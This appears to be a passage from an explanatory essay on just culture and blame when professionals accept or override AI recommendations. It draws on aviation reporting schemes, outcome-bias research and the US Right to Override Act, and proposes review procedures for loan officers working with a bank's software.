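NaviHealth's staff said they learned that disagreeing with the algorithm was risky and pointless. A company that treats disagreement this way also stops hearing about the algorithm's mistakes. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because pilots and air traffic controllers who expect punishment for their errors tend not to report them. Many aviation organisations have adopted a policy called just culture, under which they don't punish honest mistakes but still punish recklessness and deliberate harm.

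### Honest mistakes, risk-taking and recklessness

The idea owes much to James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the 1990s he argued that an organisation learns about its weaknesses only if staff report their own mistakes, which they won't do if they fear punishment. But he also thought a blanket amnesty would seem unfair to most staff. He suggested asking whether a colleague with the same training and information could have made the same mistake, in which case blaming the individual makes little sense.

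David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture to American hospitals, sorted behavior into three kinds. The table shows how each might look if Anna accepted a bad recommendation from the bank's software.

| Kind of behavior | What Anna did | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Misread a figure on a payslip | Support her and make the figure easier to read |
| Risk-taking | Stopped opening the files for small loans, because the software is nearly always right about them | Coach her and find out why she was short of time |
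| Recklessness | Knew the software was misjudging self-employed applicants and accepted its advice on them unread | Discipline her |

An ordinary log would record "accept" in all three cases, so someone has to talk to Anna to find out which case it was.

*Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (Baumgartner and Malakis, 2023) quotes the EU's legal definition of just culture, which protects people's decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training" but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Baumgartner and Malakis stress that the last three terms come from regulators, not from the study of human error. Psychology therefore can't settle where an honest mistake ends and gross negligence begins.

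Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argued that the more important question is who gets to draw that line. A bank might call Anna reckless to avoid admitting that it bought poor software, or call her mistake honest to avoid a lawsuit. European aviation has a task force in which safety experts and lawyers discuss such questions. A European judge and a representative of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, chair it jointly, according to HindSight (2023), EUROCONTROL's magazine. The task force can't bind the courts, though. Swiss courts convicted a controller over an incident that caused no injuries or damage.

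### What aviation did with its records

Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and other aviation staff. It removes the names before sharing a report. NASA is a good recipient because it has no power to punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

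The best-known example of making reporting safe is Denmark, which changed its law in 2001 so that controllers could report incidents confidentially and without penalty. The number of reports rose many times over within a year. But the law also made reporting compulsory, which could explain part of the rise, and it covered all Danish controllers at once, so there is no comparison group. The rise shows that the authorities learned more about incidents, but it doesn't show that fewer occurred.

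*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) attributes European aviation's low accident rate to technology, maintenance, safety management and teamwork as well as to safety culture, so accident figures don't show how much non-punitive reporting contributed.

Decision logs differ from these reports because staff don't choose what goes into them. Flight-data monitoring is a closer parallel. Airlines analyse data from aircraft recorders to find, for example, approaches that were too fast. Under many agreements with pilots' unions, only a small group or a single "gatekeeper", often a union representative, can find out who was flying. The gatekeeper can phone the crew to ask what happened, while managers see only the overall patterns. A bank could review staff overrides of AI recommendations in the same way.

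American controllers had a worse experience with automatic detection. In the 1980s the FAA installed software that raised an alarm when two aircraft came closer than the rules allowed. Controllers, who had previously been able to decide whether to report a small lapse, nicknamed it the "snitch patch". They could avoid the alarm by leaving more room between aircraft than the rules required, which is safe but wastes capacity. An officer who accepts doubtful recommendations to keep her name off a list of overrides protects herself in much the same way, but her caution may not be safe for other people.

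Organisations still have a reason to record errors automatically. In slides for a talk, *The future of Just Culture with AI Investigation Tools*, Vink (2023) wrote that in up to 80% of incidents, people hadn't known they were making a mistake. Vink works on human performance at Austria's air traffic control company, but the slides give no source for the figure. Even if the true share is much lower, voluntary reports will miss many errors, because people can't report what they didn't notice. This applies especially to an officer who has accepted bad advice, since she gets no sign that anything went wrong.

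### Blamed for following the AI and for ignoring it

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* comes from HAIKU, an EU-funded project on AI assistants for pilots, controllers and airports. It describes a "double bind" in which pilots are easy to blame if they ignore an AI's advice and have an accident, or if they follow advice that turns out to be unsafe. Pilots could also be blamed for leaving an optional assistant switched off, because investigators will ask whether it could have prevented the accident.

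The paper predicts that professionals who worry about this will either avoid the AI or agree with it whenever a case isn't clear-cut. They may also become less candid after an incident. A pilot who tells investigators that he considered the AI's advice but trusted his own experience may later have that statement quoted in court. *AI in Civil Aviation*, a position paper from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, similarly warns that unclear liability may lead pilots to protect themselves from liability instead of doing what is best for the flight.

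These predictions come from three experts who went through a safety culture questionnaire and judged how AI might change the answers. They didn't observe anyone using an AI. The best evidence for the prediction about agreement is still the small study of radiologists who followed wrong AI results slightly more often when they thought the results would be saved.

Baumgartner and Malakis, both air traffic controllers, ask who is to blame if an AI assistant gives a controller a peculiar suggestion and something goes wrong. They don't think just culture provides a definitive answer yet, but their reasoning suggests it is the employer. The EU definition of just culture measures a decision against the person's training, and in 2023 controllers received no formal training on AI. If an organisation hasn't taught its controllers how such systems fail, it can hardly say that a controller who trusted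 one fell short of her training. The same argument would protect Boris if the bank had never told him that its software handles irregular incomes poorly.

An employer would also share the blame, though less clearly, if an untrained officer rejected good advice because she misunderstood what the software does. However, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* warns that once a regulator has certified an AI tool as fit for purpose, people may assume that any accident must be the user's fault.

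Blaming the user can also hide a fault in the design. After the first Boeing 737 Max crash, some pilots said publicly that the crew should have known what to do. The need to change the design was not widely accepted until after the second crash.

### Why reviewers misjudge

A bank that wants to be fair still has to rely on reviewers, who often know how the loan turned out. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when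 the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

The students knew the odds the physician had faced, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from its result. Each student saw two versions of each case, one successful and one failed, far apart in the list. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, they rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and the failed version higher in only 9%.

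Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. This is closer to a real review, where the reviewer sees only one outcome for each loan. The gap between ratings after a success and after a failure was much larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The average person who read about a success rated the decision higher than roughly 78% to 86% of those who read about a failure. Even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations, so telling reviewers to ignore the outcome probably won't be enough.

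Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, prepared two versions of each of 21 anaesthesia cases, differing only in how badly the patient was injured. Expert reviewers judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

A reviewer is sometimes right to take the outcome into account. Baron and Hershey point out that if she doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a clue. Suppose half of all overrides are careless, and that 40% of careless overrides end in default compared with 20% of careful ones. If Boris overrides a recommendation to decline and the borrower defaults, the chance that he was careless rises from 1/2 to

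$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

But if the log shows what Boris knew and how he weighed it, the reviewer can judge his care directly, and the default should no longer change her mind. A thin log makes her rely on the outcome more than she needs to. This is a reason to record more at the time of the decision, even though a fuller record also exposes the officer more.

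### Who gets the blame when a person and a machine decide together

Reviewers may also blame the person too much and the machine too little. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, tested this with 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair, the actor, used the height of a rectangle on a screen to judge whether factory items were defective, with help from an alert system. The other sat behind and watched. Each pair used one system that was about as good as the actor and another that was much better.

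Douer and Meyer measure a person's share of responsibility with a formula from information theory:

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here $X$ is the person's decision and $Y$ is the system's output. $H(X)$ measures how uncertain we are about the decision before we know the output, and $H(X \mid Y)$ measures how uncertain we are once we know it. Someone who always follows the system scores 0, and someone whose decisions are independent of its output scores 1.

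| | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of someone using the system optimally | 69% | 12% |
| Actors' measured responsibility | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating of their own responsibility (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actors' responsibility (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Douer and Meyer conclude that managers may hold people responsible for bad outcomes when those people were right to trust the system. The evidence for this is thin. When the system was good, observers gave actors slightly more responsibility than the actors gave themselves. But the actors had interfered far more than they should have, so the observers may have been more accurate. With the weaker system, observers who saw it first tended to blame the errors on the actor, but those who had already watched the better system rated the weaker one below the actor.

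The observers had no power over the actors and don't seem to have affected them, since the actors behaved almost exactly as others had in an earlier experiment without observers. Being watched may matter little to people who don't expect any consequences, although these actors were students sorting rectangles and had no reputation to protect.

Douer and Meyer report that in their earlier study of a factory control room, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. The study covered a single failure scenario with simple automation.

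A bank couldn't avoid the problem by calculating responsibility from its log. Suppose the software recommends approving 50 applications and declining 50, and Anna and Boris each override it five times in each group. The formula gives both of them a responsibility of about 47%, even though Anna never changed her mind because of the software and Boris often did.

Research on cars gives stronger evidence that people blame the human. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people about a car that had been driving itself, suddenly asked the driver to take over, and crashed when the driver failed to. On a 100-point scale, people rated the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and about 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer.

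In some versions of the story, the driver's mind had wandered during the long, uneventful drive. People recognised that this made him less able to avoid the crash, but they didn't blame him less or the manufacturer more. If reviewers treat loan officers similarly, an officer who accepts a bad recommendation after 399 good ones will get the blame, though few people stay alert under those conditions.

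Blame can also shift to people because an AI can't be held responsible. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), an experiment with 199 mock jurors, about a third assigned some fault to an AI system. When the researchers explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, the AI's share of the fault often went to its user and to the victim. Similarly, a bank's disciplinary committee can discipline Boris but not the software.

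### A review procedure and the evidence for each step

A bank could reduce these problems with the five steps in the table. Each has some support, but experiments haven't yet tested them as parts of a working review.

| Step | Reason to expect it to help | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Record the officer's view before she sees the advice | It lets the bank measure reliance, and mock jurors blamed a radiologist less if he had read the scan unaided first | Whether officers enter honest first views when managers can't see them |
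| Review agreements as well as overrides | Mistakes among the agreements otherwise stay hidden | Whether officers disagree more freely as a result |
| Hide the outcome from the first reviewer | Outcome bias is large and survives good intentions | How much fairer reviews of real decisions become |
| Send findings to the software's developers | Hospitals have found faulty alerts by reading override comments | Whether lending software improves |
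| Keep the log apart from discipline | Danish controllers reported much more once reports carried no penalty | Whether this works for a log that staff can't opt out of |

Recording a first view is the riskiest step to take on its own. In Almog's study, freelancers rejected good advice when an evaluator could see them change their answers, so the bank would have to hide these entries from managers. It could also ask for a first view in only one case in ten, chosen at random, which would save time and still produce enough cases to estimate how often officers change their minds.

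The bank should sample agreements as well as overrides, because many of the mistakes may be in the agreements. Suppose officers make 1,000 decisions and override the software in 100 of them. If 30% of the overrides and 5% of the agreements are mistakes, there are 30 bad overrides and 45 bad agreements. A reviewer who reads only overrides will miss more than half of the mistakes and may conclude that disagreement is the problem. If she reads 50 of each, she can expect to find 15 bad overrides and two or three bad agreements. To estimate the totals, she has to count each bad agreement 18 times and each bad override twice, because she read 50 of the 900 agreements and 50 of the 100 overrides. The estimate will be rough, since there is about an 8% chance that her 50 agreements contain no mistakes.

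If reviewers judged each case before seeing the officer's or the AI's answer, officers could not guess the reviewers' views, and reviewers could not simply look for reasons to support one of the answers.

Hiding the outcome works only if reviewers can't guess it. If the bank reviews only loans that defaulted, everyone will know how each case ended, so it would have to mix in loans that customers repaid and applications that officers declined. Someone should still look at outcomes later. As Baron and Hershey explain, an outcome is weak evidence about the quality of one decision but can correct our beliefs about the odds in similar cases. If officers approve 200 self-employed applicants against the software's advice and nearly all of them repay, the bank has evidence that the software overestimated their risk.

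How a bank reports outcomes to its officers also matters. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people answered memory questions alone, saw an automated aid's recommendation and then answered again. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, affected how much they adjusted their trust in the aid after each question. A bank that told officers about every default as it happened could therefore make them distrust software that had given reasonable advice. Reporting totals over many cases would mislead them less.

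Both the developers and the people who know the work should see the findings. In one HAIKU trial, researchers hoped machine learning would explain recurring safety incidents at an airport, but there was too little data. When they showed the data to airport staff at a meeting, the group soon found a pattern. Loan officers might similarly recognise why the software keeps misjudging a type of applicant when the developers can't.

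A promise not to discipline people won't be enough by itself. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* notes that some aviation staff remain cautious even in anonymous and confidential surveys. If only a gatekeeper could look up officers' names, a new manager couldn't easily break a bank's promise. The bank could then base appraisals on sampled work that reviewers had judged without knowing the outcome, instead of on the officer's override rate. This is a form of process accountability.

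### What protection could hide

The strongest argument against such a policy is that it could protect people who do harm. Suppose an officer overrides the software mainly to reject applicants from one ethnic group. Each decision may come with a plausible reason, and only her whole record would reveal the pattern. If managers can't see named data, they may never find out. A gatekeeper could look for such patterns and report them, but each report would make other officers trust the log a little less. The bank could limit this loss of trust by announcing in advance what the gatekeeper must report, such as discrimination, fraud and falsified entries.

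Marx's middle category is harder to handle. An officer who has stopped opening files puts other people's applications at risk, and coaching may not change her. If her employer never goes further than coaching, it would be unfair to her colleagues and customers. But if it disciplines her based on the log, other officers will learn to open files without reading them.

People harmed by a decision also have a claim to the record. An applicant whom the bank wrongly rejected, or a patient whose doctor dismissed a correct warning, may have no other evidence of what happened. Closing the record to courts would deprive them of that evidence, but opening all of it would lead staff to write with a lawsuit in mind. Many US states handle a similar conflict in hospitals by giving patients access to their charts while keeping doctors' reviews of each other's work confidential. A bank could likewise disclose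 the recommendation, the decision and the reasons given at the time, but keep later discussions with the safety team private, though a lawyer might still read an officer's reason for an override.

### Legal protection for people who override AI

The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a US Senate bill, would put several of these steps into law for health care. It would require employers to let health professionals override an AI's output when they judge that this is right for the patient, and would bar employers from punishing them for it. The bill counts a bad performance review or a missed promotion as punishment. It covers staff who decide on insurance coverage as well as those who treat patients, so it would probably reach jobs like those at NaviHealth.

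The bill defines "override data" to include records of agreement as well as disagreement, and employers would have to prohibit sharing this data about identifiable professionals. Employers would also have to train staff on the AI's limitations and set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers. Staff could report outputs they often had to override, and the employer would have to review those reports. An employer that retaliated could face a civil penalty of up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations, and the professional could sue.

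The bill would stop employers from punishing doctors for rejecting the AI's advice, but an injured patient could still sue for malpractice over an override, and a jury could hold the override against the doctor. The ban on sharing doesn't apply when a hospital explains a decision to a patient or when a case goes to court.

The bill leaves two gaps. It doesn't define "sharing", so a hospital might argue that a manager who looks up a doctor's override rate in the hospital's own system isn't sharing anything. And its ban on punishment covers only people who override, so a nurse who followed bad advice would have no such protection, although she faces the same double bind. She could be safer from punishment by her employer if she disagreed with the AI. That may help offset pressure to agree where managers favour the AI, but it could encourage needless overrides elsewhere.

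Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on 9 October 2025, and it went to a committee. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025), which tracks the bill, lists no action after that date. The bill would leave state laws and union contracts in force, so unions could negotiate stronger terms whether or not it passes.

In Europe, the definition of just culture already gives aviation staff some protection. It covers decisions in general, so it should cover a decision to reject an AI's advice if that decision fits the person's training. The EU's AI Act gives loan officers no equivalent protection, because its articles on human oversight don't forbid employers from counting an officer's overrides and holding them against the officer.
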